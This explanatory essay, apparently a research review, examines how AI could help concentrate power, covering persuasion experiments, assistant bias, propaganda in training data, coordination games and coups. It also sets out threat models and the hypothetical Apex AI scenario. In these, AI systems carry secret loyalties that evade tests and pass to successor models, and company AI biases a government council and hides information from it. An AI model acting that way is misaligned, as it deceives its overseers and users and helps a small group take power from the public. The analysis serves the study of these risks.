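A company has the most reason to steer its users on subjects that affect its business. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models with *DarkBench*, a set of 660 questions designed to reveal manipulative behaviour. Some of the questions tested for this kind of steering by having models compare or recommend AI products, and some models favoured their own developer's.

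Grok went further in November 2025, when it told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said people had manipulated Grok with tricky questions. This claim about his fitness, like Grok's claims in the "white genocide" episode, was too absurd to mislead many people. There is much less evidence on whether assistants favor their makers where it would matter more, such as in a summary of a lawsuit or a proposed AI law.

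Governments can also require bias. Chinese rules from 2023 oblige public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. This affects people outside China too, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Anyone with the skill and computing power can retrain an open-weight model to correct this, which users of a closed model can't do. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects like Tiananmen.

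### State propaganda in training data

A government can influence AI models without owning or regulating the companies that make them, because developers train models on text from across the internet. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found that models give more favourable answers about governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Because this is only a correlation, they also studied China in more detail. They found text from state-controlled media in training data, and when they trained an open-weight model further on such text, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. Commercial models also gave more positive answers about these leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

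Much of this influence may be accidental, since China's state media were writing for Chinese readers. But the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, seems to be aimed at AI. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 and has very few human readers. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots and reported in March 2025 that they repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

A later study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), found much less Russian disinformation. Chatbots repeated it in only 5% of their answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%. Most of these references came in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The chatbots seem to have used these sites because little else was available, which suggests that publishing accurate reports on obscure subjects would help.

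Forethought worries that AI-written propaganda could become entrenched as other errors do, by passing from one generation of models to the next. The Chinese findings show that propaganda in training data can influence a model, but they don't show that the bias grows with each generation.

### What makes AI persuasive

Researchers have measured open persuasion far better than hidden bias. The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, they rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100.

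Conversations with AI were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word AI-written message. At least a third of the effect remained a month later. The researchers then compared ways of making models more persuasive and checked 466,769 of the models' claims.

| Change | Gain in persuasion, in percentage points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size | 3.5 | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
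| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | In the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims accurate instead of 78% |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 | More accurate, if later training is the same |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 | – |

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and other techniques from psychology were less persuasive. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, which left people little chance to check any of them. False claims seem to have been a by-product rather than the cause of the persuasion. A model instructed to invent information made more false claims but did not persuade more people.

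The researchers estimate that a model combining the most effective methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

These results have mixed implications for concentrated power. Owning the biggest model gives only a small advantage in persuasion. A model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o once the software chose its replies. Small groups, including those that want to spread extremism, can therefore run persuasive AI. But the newer GPT-4o's lead came from its maker's training methods, and a company could keep such methods to itself.

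In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested how chatbots influence voters in real elections. Two months before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in the two previous elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) summarises the results.

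Here too, the chatbots persuaded people mainly with facts, and they became much less persuasive without them. Chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had instructed all of them to be truthful. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) attributes this to imbalances in the models' knowledge. A campaign could therefore mislead voters through a chatbot without meaning to.

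### AI against expert persuaders

By 2026, AI was more persuasive in text conversations than elite human debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved people's views 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It beat the canvassers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2.

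The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, at about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words almost instantly. This suggests that AI wins by saying more, and it may do less well in speech, because people can't take in spoken words that quickly.

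AI also got people to act. After a conversation about Save the Children, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that fact-filled conversations, which are best at changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act.

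Most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign could speak to voters just before polling day, so fading would matter less to it than to someone who wants to change a society's views permanently.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. If only rich companies, parties and states have the best systems, they will win more arguments. If everyone has them, power could still go to the companies that build them, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. Suppose a trade union and an employers' group both hire the same model before a vote on working hours. If its maker has trained it to argue cautiously for unions, the employers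 will have an advantage even though both sides use the same model. The researchers also describe a more hopeful outcome, where cheap persuasion helps small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

People are unlikely to notice when such a model makes false claims. In the experiments, the share of false claims a persuader made had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied.

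### Persuasion in ordinary life

Researchers pay the people in these experiments to discuss politics with AI assistants, which most people seldom do otherwise. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every five months. Only about 0.01% of conversations included a request for advice on how to vote.

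Even at that rate, an assistant that handled 100 million conversations a day would get about 10,000 such requests. Velez and colleagues expect people who raise politics to be the most politically engaged and therefore the hardest to persuade. That may not apply to someone who asks which of two unfamiliar candidates to choose for county treasurer. A biased answer could matter most in such a contest, because the voter may know nothing else about the candidates.

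People had many opportunities to use AI this way in the US midterm elections of November 2026. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described voters who had ChatGPT research their ballots. The day before the election, McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Campaigns also tried AI that exchanges text messages with voters, mainly to hear from more of them but sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

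None of these reports measured whether AI changed any votes. Two weeks after the election, Tadepalli (2026) asked in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* why a technology that beats expert persuaders, and that every campaign can buy, had had no visible effect. He concludes that AI's success in studies has not carried over to the real world. In the Forethought article *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thinks that is probably right but warns that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in maths or cybersecurity.

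The lack of a visible effect in the midterms is weaker evidence than the eight-week experiment, because campaigns had only just begun to use AI for conversations and an effect of one percentage point would be almost impossible to detect in election results. But a very large effect would probably have been noticed, so the midterms count against the more dramatic predictions.

### Distraction

Distraction only has to keep people busy with something else, so it can work without persuading them of anything. Suppose that ten of the hundred posts in a town's online forum one day are about a bribery scandal, and a resident reads 20 posts at random. She has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one about the scandal. Someone could reduce that chance to 18% by adding 900 posts about football and the weather, without lying to her or deleting anything.

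The Chinese government has used social media posts to distract the public on a very large scale. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, not Engaged Argument* (2017), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts used leaked emails from a local propaganda office to identify posts that government workers had written while posing as ordinary citizens. They estimate that the government produced about 448 million such posts a year. The workers hardly ever argued with critics and mostly praised the country and its history, in bursts that often came when protests seemed possible.

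Open censorship can backfire because it makes people suspicious, so they look for other sources, as the philosopher Keith Harris explains in *On Epistemic Domination* on the Blog of the APA. Some governments therefore prefer "porous censorship", which leaves unwelcome information available but makes it inconvenient to reach and easy to overlook. Others want to disorient people. Someone who hears five contradictory accounts of a plane crash may give up on finding the true one, which can suit a government that couldn't make anyone believe its own version.

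Inconvenience works because many people aren't looking for political news. For *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software to get around China's internet controls. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. When the researchers also encouraged students to visit those sites for a few months, many kept reading them afterwards, so their lack of interest was partly a habit that could change.

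Distraction may work in democracies too. *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion in the age of social media* (Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker, 2020) compared Donald Trump's posts with news coverage during his first term. When The New York Times and ABC News reported more on the investigation into Russian interference, Trump posted more about unrelated subjects such as jobs and immigration, and coverage of the investigation then fell. The study couldn't establish whether Trump did this on purpose, and other events may explain part of the pattern.

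AI makes distracting material easier to produce. Forethought suggests that someone could use AI to obscure important information with technicalities, or to publish large numbers of readable reports on other subjects. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found that a Russian-linked website published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it began using OpenAI's models, and that the articles remained as persuasive to survey readers as before. But the study doesn't show that the extra articles drew attention away from anything, and there are still no good measurements of AI-driven distraction.

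AI can also help people resist distraction. An assistant that reads all 1,000 forum posts could tell the resident about the scandal in one sentence. But she would then rely on the assistant to judge what is important, and whoever runs the assistant could make it leave out the scandal without having to write any posts.

### The case against alarm

Predictions that AI would flood the world with effective lies have been wrong so far. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier responded to three common fears and explained why they expected such predictions to be wrong.

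- Quantity. False stories were already cheap and plentiful, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. A small group of strong partisans, and people who distrust institutions, read most of them. Demand limits how far such stories spread, and AI doesn't create more demand.
- Quality. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the improved lies. AI can help honest journalists too. Because reliable news is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of false stories 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable ones to tip the balance.
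- Personalisation. Political messages that are tailored to the individual have small effects, partly because people ignore them. Reaching people also costs more than writing the message, and AI that writes text doesn't make it cheaper.

Two years later, Simon and Altay (2025) looked back at the 2024 elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* and found that AI's predicted effects had not happened. Traditional sources of influence had mattered much more.

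The later experiments support much of this. Personalisation added less than half a point to persuasion, and in the eight-week experiment the hidden message often failed to reach people and did little to persuade those it reached. The 2023 essay was less accurate about quality, since AI has proved extremely persuasive in conversation. Simon accepts this in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) but still thinks it will be hard to turn that ability into real influence.

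The 2023 essay acknowledges two limits. Most of its evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, so AI might do more harm elsewhere. It also sets aside, as speculation, the possibility that chatbots might form relationships with people and then mislead them. That possibility is harder to dismiss now that people talk to assistants every day.

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that careless use of AI by governments, parties and newspapers could erode trust in all of them. The belief that politicians use AI to rig elections could do damage even if it is false.

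Another objection is that people will discount what a biased assistant tells them. Hadshar's interviewer at 80,000 Hours suggested that an ordinary ChatGPT user doesn't expect impartial answers about OpenAI. If people are suspicious of whatever an assistant tells them about the company that made it, companies will struggle to use their assistants to protect themselves.

### Hadshar's replies

Hadshar agrees that things may turn out fine, but she doesn't expect people to keep getting their news mainly from mainstream outlets. She thinks events will move so fast, and AI will produce so much material, that nobody will be able to keep up without AI to choose what deserves attention. If she is right, evidence about who reads false stories today will be little help in predicting the future, because readers will reach every outlet through an assistant. The surveys of chatbot use show that this hasn't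 happened yet for news.

On distrust, she points out that people could have dismissed everything on the internet but instead developed habits about what to believe there. She thinks people might stop using blatantly biased assistants, which would limit the damage. Milder bias worries her more, because people would find it harder to agree to stop. The eight-week experiment fits this fairly well. Participants with the biased assistant noticed something, but they trusted it as much as the other group trusted theirs and used it just as often, although the researchers paid them for a minimum number of conversations.

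Hadshar also thinks that some small groups restrain the powerful more than the general public does. She asks how journalists and the Supreme Court will get and analyse their information in 10 or 20 years. Legislators are another such group, since a few hundred of them decide what a government may do.

Most people rarely talk to an assistant about politics, which makes hidden persuasion harder, but this obstacle may not protect these groups. A legislator's aide, for example, might discuss politics with an assistant all day. The aide may have firm political opinions and be hard to persuade, but a biased assistant wouldn't need to change those opinions. If it summarised a 900-page bill and left out a clause that exempted AI companies from inspection, the aide might never learn that the clause existed.

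The persuasion experiments measured people's opinions rather than what they failed to find out, and they recruited members of the public rather than clerks, reporters or legislative staff. People in those jobs often have colleagues and opponents who read the same documents and might notice a clause that an assistant left out, unless they all use the same assistant. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders could detect covert persuasion by regularly asking an assistant the same questions and watching for changes in its answers. This would work well against a bias that affects all users, but it could miss one that appears only in answers to a few hundred chosen accounts.

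## How confusion helps a group seize or keep power

An aide who never hears about a clause can't object to it, but a group that wants to take over a country has to get past millions of people, nearly all of whom would be worse off. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, made this her main remaining objection, asking why such a large majority wouldn't get its way. Extreme concentration of power would hurt the general public, most of today's elites and every AI company that isn't sure of winning the race, and democracies already have institutions meant to prevent it.

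Hadshar argues that existing limits on power developed over centuries to work at human speed, and AI may let a small group act too fast for them. People may also be too confused to see what is happening. Influential people may be preoccupied with the threat of war and unable to tell ordinary corruption from a change that will permanently end their influence. Others may accept money to go along with the change. She adds that companies and countries are already racing for dominance in AI, although this may not be in their interests.

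### Why agreement isn't enough

Suppose a president cancels an election, and everyone wants the president gone. A big enough protest would force the president out, but people have to decide whether to join before they know how many others will. If the protest fails, people who joined may lose their jobs or go to prison.

Economists study this problem with a regime-change game. Each person who takes part gives up *c* whether or not the regime falls, and gains 1 if it does. The regime's strength is the share of people it can withstand, so a regime with a strength of 0.3 falls if more than 30% of people take part.

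If everybody knew that the strength was exactly 0.5, there would be two possible outcomes, each fulfilling people's expectations. They would all join and win if they expected everyone else to join, or all stay at home if they expected nobody else to join.

In practice, people have only a rough idea of how strong a regime is, based on things like rumours and how nervous the police look. Suppose each person's impression equals the true strength plus a small random error, and nobody has any useful shared information about that strength. Then only one outcome is possible, in which each person joins if the regime looks weaker to them than a certain cut-off.

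To find out which regimes fall, consider a woman whose impression is exactly at the cut-off. She doesn't know whether other people's impressions are more or less encouraging than hers, so she thinks that any share of them from 0% to 100% is equally likely to join. If θ is the strength at which a regime just survives, the chance that more than that share will join is 1 − θ. She is undecided, so this chance must equal her cost:

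1 − θ = *c*, which means θ = 1 − *c*

If taking part reduces a person's payoff by 0.4, regimes with a strength below 0.6 fall. A regime at 0.7 survives, although it would fall if everyone joined, and each person would then be better off by 0.6. A regime can therefore survive even if nobody wants it.

Fear makes this worse. If the cost rises to 0.8, only regimes weaker than 0.2 fall. The game also leaves out a real obstacle, which is that people who stay at home benefit from a successful uprising too and may leave the risk to others.

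Committed activists make an uprising easier. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2026) adds a group of people who join regardless of what they see. If 10% of people are in this group and everyone else knows it, the threshold in the example rises from 0.60 to 0.64.

### Making a regime look stronger than it is

A regime can also survive by changing what people see. Suppose people's impressions contain normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a cost of 0.4, they join if the regime looks weaker than about 0.625. Now the regime makes itself look 0.1 stronger to everyone, perhaps with films of loyal troops, and nobody suspects anything. People keep the same cut-off, but fewer of them think the regime is weak enough. The new threshold is the solution of

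θ = Φ((0.625 − 0.1 − θ) / 0.1)

The right-hand side is the share of people whose impression is below the cut-off, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The solution is about 0.52. A regime with a strength of 0.55 would have fallen without the films but survives with them, even though nobody likes or fears it any more than before.

The same deception has more effect when people's impressions are more precise. If the typical error is 0.5, impressions vary so much that the deception changes few decisions, and the threshold drops only to 0.56. If the typical error is 0.01, nearly everyone's impression shifts past the cut-off together, and the threshold drops to 0.50.

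People who suspect manipulation are harder to fool, but they can still be wrong. They could correct for exaggeration if every regime overstated its strength by the same amount, but very strong regimes don't need to exaggerate, and very weak ones can't save themselves that way. So people can't be sure whether a regime that looks strong really is.

*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) models a regime that manipulates information and citizens who suspect it of doing so. Manipulation makes the regime harder to overthrow if each source of information is precise enough. Adding more sources makes the regime easier to overthrow because it has to spend resources distorting more of them, unless controlling many sources takes few more resources than controlling a handful.

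AI could create that exception. A government that wants to influence a hundred newspapers has to deal with a hundred editors, while a company that runs a popular assistant can change every conversation by editing one set of standing instructions. But if people use many competing assistants that learn from different sources, a regime has more assistants and sources to distort.

The regime's opponents can use propaganda too. In Lukyanov and Makhmudova's game, an opposition leader can pay to make the regime look weaker. When the regime is close to collapse, it spends nothing on propaganda, while the opposition spends more if people's impressions are clearer. But the regime gives up so easily only because, in the game, a ruler who barely survives is no better off than one who resigns. A real ruler who expected to go to prison would probably fight much harder. Lukyanov and Makhmudova also acknowledge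 that their game may exaggerate the power of propaganda because it assumes citizens are trusting.

Real regimes combine methods. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, argues that researchers should study censorship, propaganda, surveillance and repression as parts of one system. In the example, raising the cost of protest from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.60 to 0.50. Making the regime look 0.1 stronger lowers it from 0.60 to 0.52, and doing both lowers it to 0.42. Surveillance can raise the cost for the people most likely to protest without frightening everyone else. But the game covers only one decision. Talgatova notes that the long-term effects of information control on public opinion and regime stability are still unsettled.

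### Coups and the appearance of victory

During a coup, soldiers face a similar choice. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concludes that a coup is a coordination game, in which soldiers mainly want to do what other soldiers do, rather than a battle won by the stronger side or an election won by the more popular one.

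Coup plotters try to make their victory look certain because an officer who backs the losing side may be shot. Officers also told Singh that they were reluctant to sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause or make them fight their own comrades, which helps explain why most coups involve little violence. Plotters therefore seize the main broadcasting station and announce that they have already won. In On the Media's *Breaking news consumers handbook military coup edition*, Singh says such announcements are usually premature but can become true, because commanders who believe them start to obey the plotters.

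The same method can defeat a coup. When officers tried to take over Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform to oppose them, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating them. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, so commanders couldn't see who was in charge. Meanwhile, President Erdoğan appeared on CNN Türk, which the plotters had not yet shut down.

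Turkey is also a problem for Singh's theory. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz points out that the plotters controlled the state broadcaster and took over CNN Türk and a major newspaper, yet failed. Singh can reply that their message was poor, but the theory becomes hard to test if every failure is blamed on messaging. In another of his cases, a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana, the plotters spread a lot of confusion but failed when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested them. Rabinowitz suspects that support often comes before the broadcast, and that plotters can reach a television studio and speak convincingly because people already regard the government as illegitimate.

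The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is better evidence for Singh's argument. The plotters lost even though all the high-level officers supported the coup, which gave them far more force than their opponents.

Records of past coups are hard to interpret because plotters choose when to act. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models plotters who wait until their chances justify the risk of being hanged. In this model, the share of coups that succeed reflects how much risk plotters accept and is weak evidence of how well governments defend themselves. If AI made governments easier to overthrow, the number of attempts would probably rise before the success rate did.

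In Capozza's model, the outcome of a coup depends on weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra people in the crowd make no difference. This suggests that the public's understanding may matter less on the night of a coup than what a few hundred officers near the capital believe. The public has more influence beforehand, when it can object to a leader who is gradually taking control of the army, and afterwards, when it can refuse to cooperate.

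### Whether the press falls first

Most democracies that decline today do so gradually, under elected leaders. Researchers disagree about whether those leaders usually attack the press first. If they do, that is some evidence that keeping people uninformed makes the later steps of the decline easier.

The *Democracy Report 2026* from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that measures democracy, describes freedom of expression as the hardest-hit aspect of democracy, with declines in 44 countries in 2025. According to KEYT, the report calls free speech rights "often the first 'domino' to fall". Hellmeier and colleagues earlier compared the eight countries where democracy declined most between 2010 and 2020, and found that governments there typically repressed the media, universities and civil society before they interfered with elections.

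But *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022) found a different order in 69 episodes of democratic decline since 1900. Checks within the state, such as courts and legislatures, weakened first, followed by the media and civil society, and then by elections and parties. The researchers had expected the media and civil society to weaken first. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025) found the same order in an updated set of 63 episodes, and also found that the media and civil society decline later in the current wave of backsliding than in earlier periods. *How Democracies Die* (Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt, 2018) likewise argues that leaders begin by capturing courts and law enforcement.

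These studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Leaders can attack the press most often but attack something else first. The eight worst cases of one decade may also be unusual. Sato and colleagues infer the order from how high each indicator is during an episode, not from when it starts to fall. If a country's courts scored 2 out of 4 at the start and its press scored 4, the courts could appear to have declined first even if leaders attacked the press first.

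The order also varies between countries. Sato and colleagues found that the media and civil society decline earlier in countries with long experience of democracy, possibly because their courts and legislatures are harder to weaken. Early attacks on the press are therefore more likely in old democracies, some of which are home to the leading AI companies.

Attacking institutions and attacking information also overlap. Oversight bodies and legislative inquiries exist largely to discover what a government is doing, so weakening them keeps people uninformed even if newspapers remain free. Episodes that began with weaker oversight of the executive, a legislature less able to investigate, or a less independent election authority typically ended in the breakdown of democracy. But democracy survived in only seven of the 69 episodes, so it is hard to tell which early steps are most dangerous.

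Hadshar's argument that a well-informed public would deny an autocrat a majority applies only to some kinds of backsliding. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* takes four routes from work by Riedl and colleagues:

| Route | Examples | Needs a majority? |
|---|---|---|
| A strong party captures the legislature | India, Turkey, Hungary | Yes, in the legislature |
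| A populist president appeals directly to voters | Venezuela | Yes, among voters |
| The executive seizes power from weak opponents | Tunisia, Brazil | No |
| Elites make deals with each other | Indonesia, Guatemala | No |

On the last two routes, the public would have to pressure courts, legislators or officials, who may be too weak to respond or may be part of the deal.

### What AI changes for plotters

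Singh considers the central problem in coups to be that soldiers wait to see who will win, and AI could remove that problem. A military robot that obeys a particular person has no career or family to protect, and it would follow orders without first hearing on the radio that the coup had succeeded. In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI.

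Plotters could also hack into many military systems at once and disable or use them, as Hadshar notes in her article for 80,000 Hours. A secret loyalty in an AI system would be harder to notice, because the system would behave normally in tests while serving one person, such as the chief executive of the company that built it.

A secret loyalty could spread because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. The chief executive would need to corrupt only one generation, which would then pass the loyalty on to the next. If the company had a large lead, the government would have little choice but to buy from it. Only the company's own models might be capable enough to inspect the systems properly, and those models could have the same loyalty. Years later, the owner could order the systems to seize control. In her interview, Hadshar adds that the systems might only have to ignore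 certain orders, so the takeover would not need an armed assault.

With AI helpers, plotters would also need fewer human accomplices who might expose them. If each accomplice independently has a 2% chance of exposing the plot, a group of 100 has about a 13% chance of keeping it secret, and a group of 10 has an 82% chance. In practice, one leak makes others more likely, and a small group of engineers may include someone who objects strongly. An AI helper might also refuse an order or report it, and its logs could provide evidence that an unrecorded conversation would not.

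Another obstacle, Qureshi points out, is that armed forces are slow to buy new technology, partly because existing suppliers resist it. This doesn't reassure Hadshar, because an army with little practice in checking AI might suddenly buy a lot of it in a crisis. People who want power might also hesitate to rely on AI if they feared it would turn on them.

A group could seize power without replacing every soldier and official with machines. A few battalions have sometimes taken over a country because the rest of the army believed they had won. A small force of loyal drones could do the same if its owner also controlled what everyone else heard, because human soldiers and officials would still have to decide whether to resist.

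Their decisions depend partly on what they know about each other. Singh told On the Media that Twitter is good at spreading information but spreads it privately, whereas a television broadcast also lets viewers know that everyone else has seen it. AI assistants are even more private. If a million people ask their assistants whether a coup is failing and all get an accurate answer, each of them still doesn't know what the others have heard. An assistant could help by pointing to a public source and reporting how many other people had seen it, but users would have to trust the figure.

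Fake video could weaken public broadcasts as well. Singh advises people judging a coup to look for names and faces, because a general who shows his face probably expects to win. That is poor advice if plotters can fake a speech by the defence minister. People might also dismiss a real speech as a fake, so a president could find it harder to defeat a coup with a broadcast, as King Juan Carlos did.

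Controlling every source would still be hard. Plotters could often take over one station when the state ran broadcasting, but today they have to deal with satellite channels, social media and foreign news. AI would make control easier only if most people relied on a few assistants, and few people used chatbots for news in 2025.

Speed can help plotters even if everyone eventually learns the truth. Suppose the penalty for resisting a decree is 0.2 on the day a president announces it, and 0.6 once the police answer to a new commander. In the regime-change game, a president with strength 0.5 would fall if people acted on the first day and survive if they waited. AI that plans the dismissals, writes the legal orders and organises the arrests in advance would give people less time to resist before the penalty rises.

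### The Apex AI scenario

Hadshar's article for 80,000 Hours includes a made-up story in which a company gains enormous power without a coup. In 2029, an American company called Apex AI builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its models improve very quickly, and rivals, including some in China, follow within months. The US government fears losing to China and puts all American AI development under a secret Oversight Council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

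By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with Paradox AI because the combined company would control 60% of the computing power for American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would cause an economic collapse and let China overtake the United States. All the council's AI runs on Apex's technology and subtly favours Apex, but less advanced models can't detect the bias. When citizens ask their own AI assistants, mostly made by Apex or Paradox, they get persuasive arguments for the merger. The president's proposal quietly fails.

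By 2035, the American economy has tripled in size while other countries have stagnated. The executives of Apex and Paradox control the AI systems that write most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and decide what the other members see. Because the executives already have this much influence over the council's decisions, they don't need to seize it outright, though they could.

| Step | What mainly makes it possible | Would better public understanding stop it? |
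|---|---|---|
| Apex's AI pulls ahead | Technology | No |
| The government centralises AI development | Fear of China and state authority | Possibly, if people saw the risks of a secret council |
| AI companies provide most tax revenue | Money | No, though voters could demand safeguards |
| The president drops the case against the merger | Biased analysis, backed by economic dependence | Quite possibly |
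| Company AI filters what the council sees | Control of information | Quite possibly, if members noticed |
| The executives could take over by force | Overwhelming capability | Probably too late |

The merger is the step that depends most clearly on epistemics. A president with an independent economic forecast might have discovered that the warning of collapse was false, and would have had a better chance of winning. But a win wouldn't have been guaranteed, because the government would still have depended on Apex and Paradox for its revenue, and they could have threatened to cut investment if they lost.

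The story also depends on several safeguards failing together. The officials on the council would have to accept one company's systems for security, data and advice, although governments have good reason to want a second supplier. Foreign governments and outside researchers would have to miss the bias or fail to convince anyone of it. Paradox has the skill to expose Apex and stays quiet only because it wants the merger too. A story with this many steps shows how money and biased information could work together, but it isn't evidence that they will.

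### When people understand but can't act

Better information helps people only if they can act on it. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that it is hard for a government to cancel an election today because workers can strike and damage the economy. If AI does most of the work, a strike won't hurt the people in power, and if AI also runs the army, an armed uprising won't succeed.

The regime-change game can include this loss of leverage. Suppose only a share *k* of the people who join can put any pressure on the regime, because machines have taken over everyone else's work. The threshold becomes *k*(1 − *c*). With a cost of 0.4, this gives:

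| Share of people with leverage | Strongest regime that falls when people are unsure of each other | Strongest regime that falls if everyone trusts everyone else to join |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Perfect confidence in each other raises the threshold by 0.40 when everyone has leverage, but by only 0.04 when a tenth of people do. Understanding is therefore most useful before people lose their economic and military importance. Hadshar thinks people may have more leverage than today for a period, because manual work could become more valuable while AI takes over office work. They could use that time to strengthen their institutions, provided they saw the need.

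Polls in autumn 2026 show that people are already worried about AI. Worried people can also learn from published polls that others feel the same way, which the citizens in the game don't know. This makes it less likely that a company could gain control of a country unnoticed.

But polls are a poor guide to whether people can stop a seizure of power. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* gives an example. Its author had predicted that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely, because surveys showed an overwhelming majority rejected military rule. Singh objected, citing Mali, and the author later agreed that using such surveys to predict support for a coup had been a mistake.

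People can also worry about AI without worrying about who controls it. Hadshar imagines a future United States that still holds elections, where people have lost their jobs and vote for whoever offers the most generous government payments. Party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies, so every candidate approves of what those companies do. A few rich people decide foreign policy and investment. Voters understand their immediate interests quite well, but they don't ask for stronger limits on power because the payments seem more urgent.

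A group that has taken power could also be harder to remove than past dictatorships. Other countries conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union had visible rivals that were run differently and did better. If one group controlled the whole world, its subjects would have no other country to help them or to compare their own with. Hadshar is still sceptical of claims that a regime could last forever, because things may change in ways nobody has imagined.

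### How central power grabs are

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says that she and Davidson disagree about how much of the danger comes from power grabs. She stresses that they both worry about military coups and that he also takes wealth and epistemics seriously, but she thinks those two factors are "more important on the margin" than he does. Davidson might describe the disagreement differently.

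How fast AI improves probably affects which view is closer to the truth. If one company's AI improved so fast that it could secretly build a robot army, it could take over before propaganda or biased advice had time to change much. Hadshar thinks epistemics may matter more if progress is slower, because people then have time to resist, and those who want power have time to confuse them. But even with slower progress, a head of state could stage a coup by filling the army with AI loyal to them personally, including when several equally advanced companies were selling AI.

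A power grab can depend on confusion, as Singh's plotters show. But a group with enough loyal machines to win without human help wouldn't need soldiers or citizens to believe it had won. People would have to stop it earlier, when a legislature approved the contract for the machines or an engineer noticed something odd in how they were trained.

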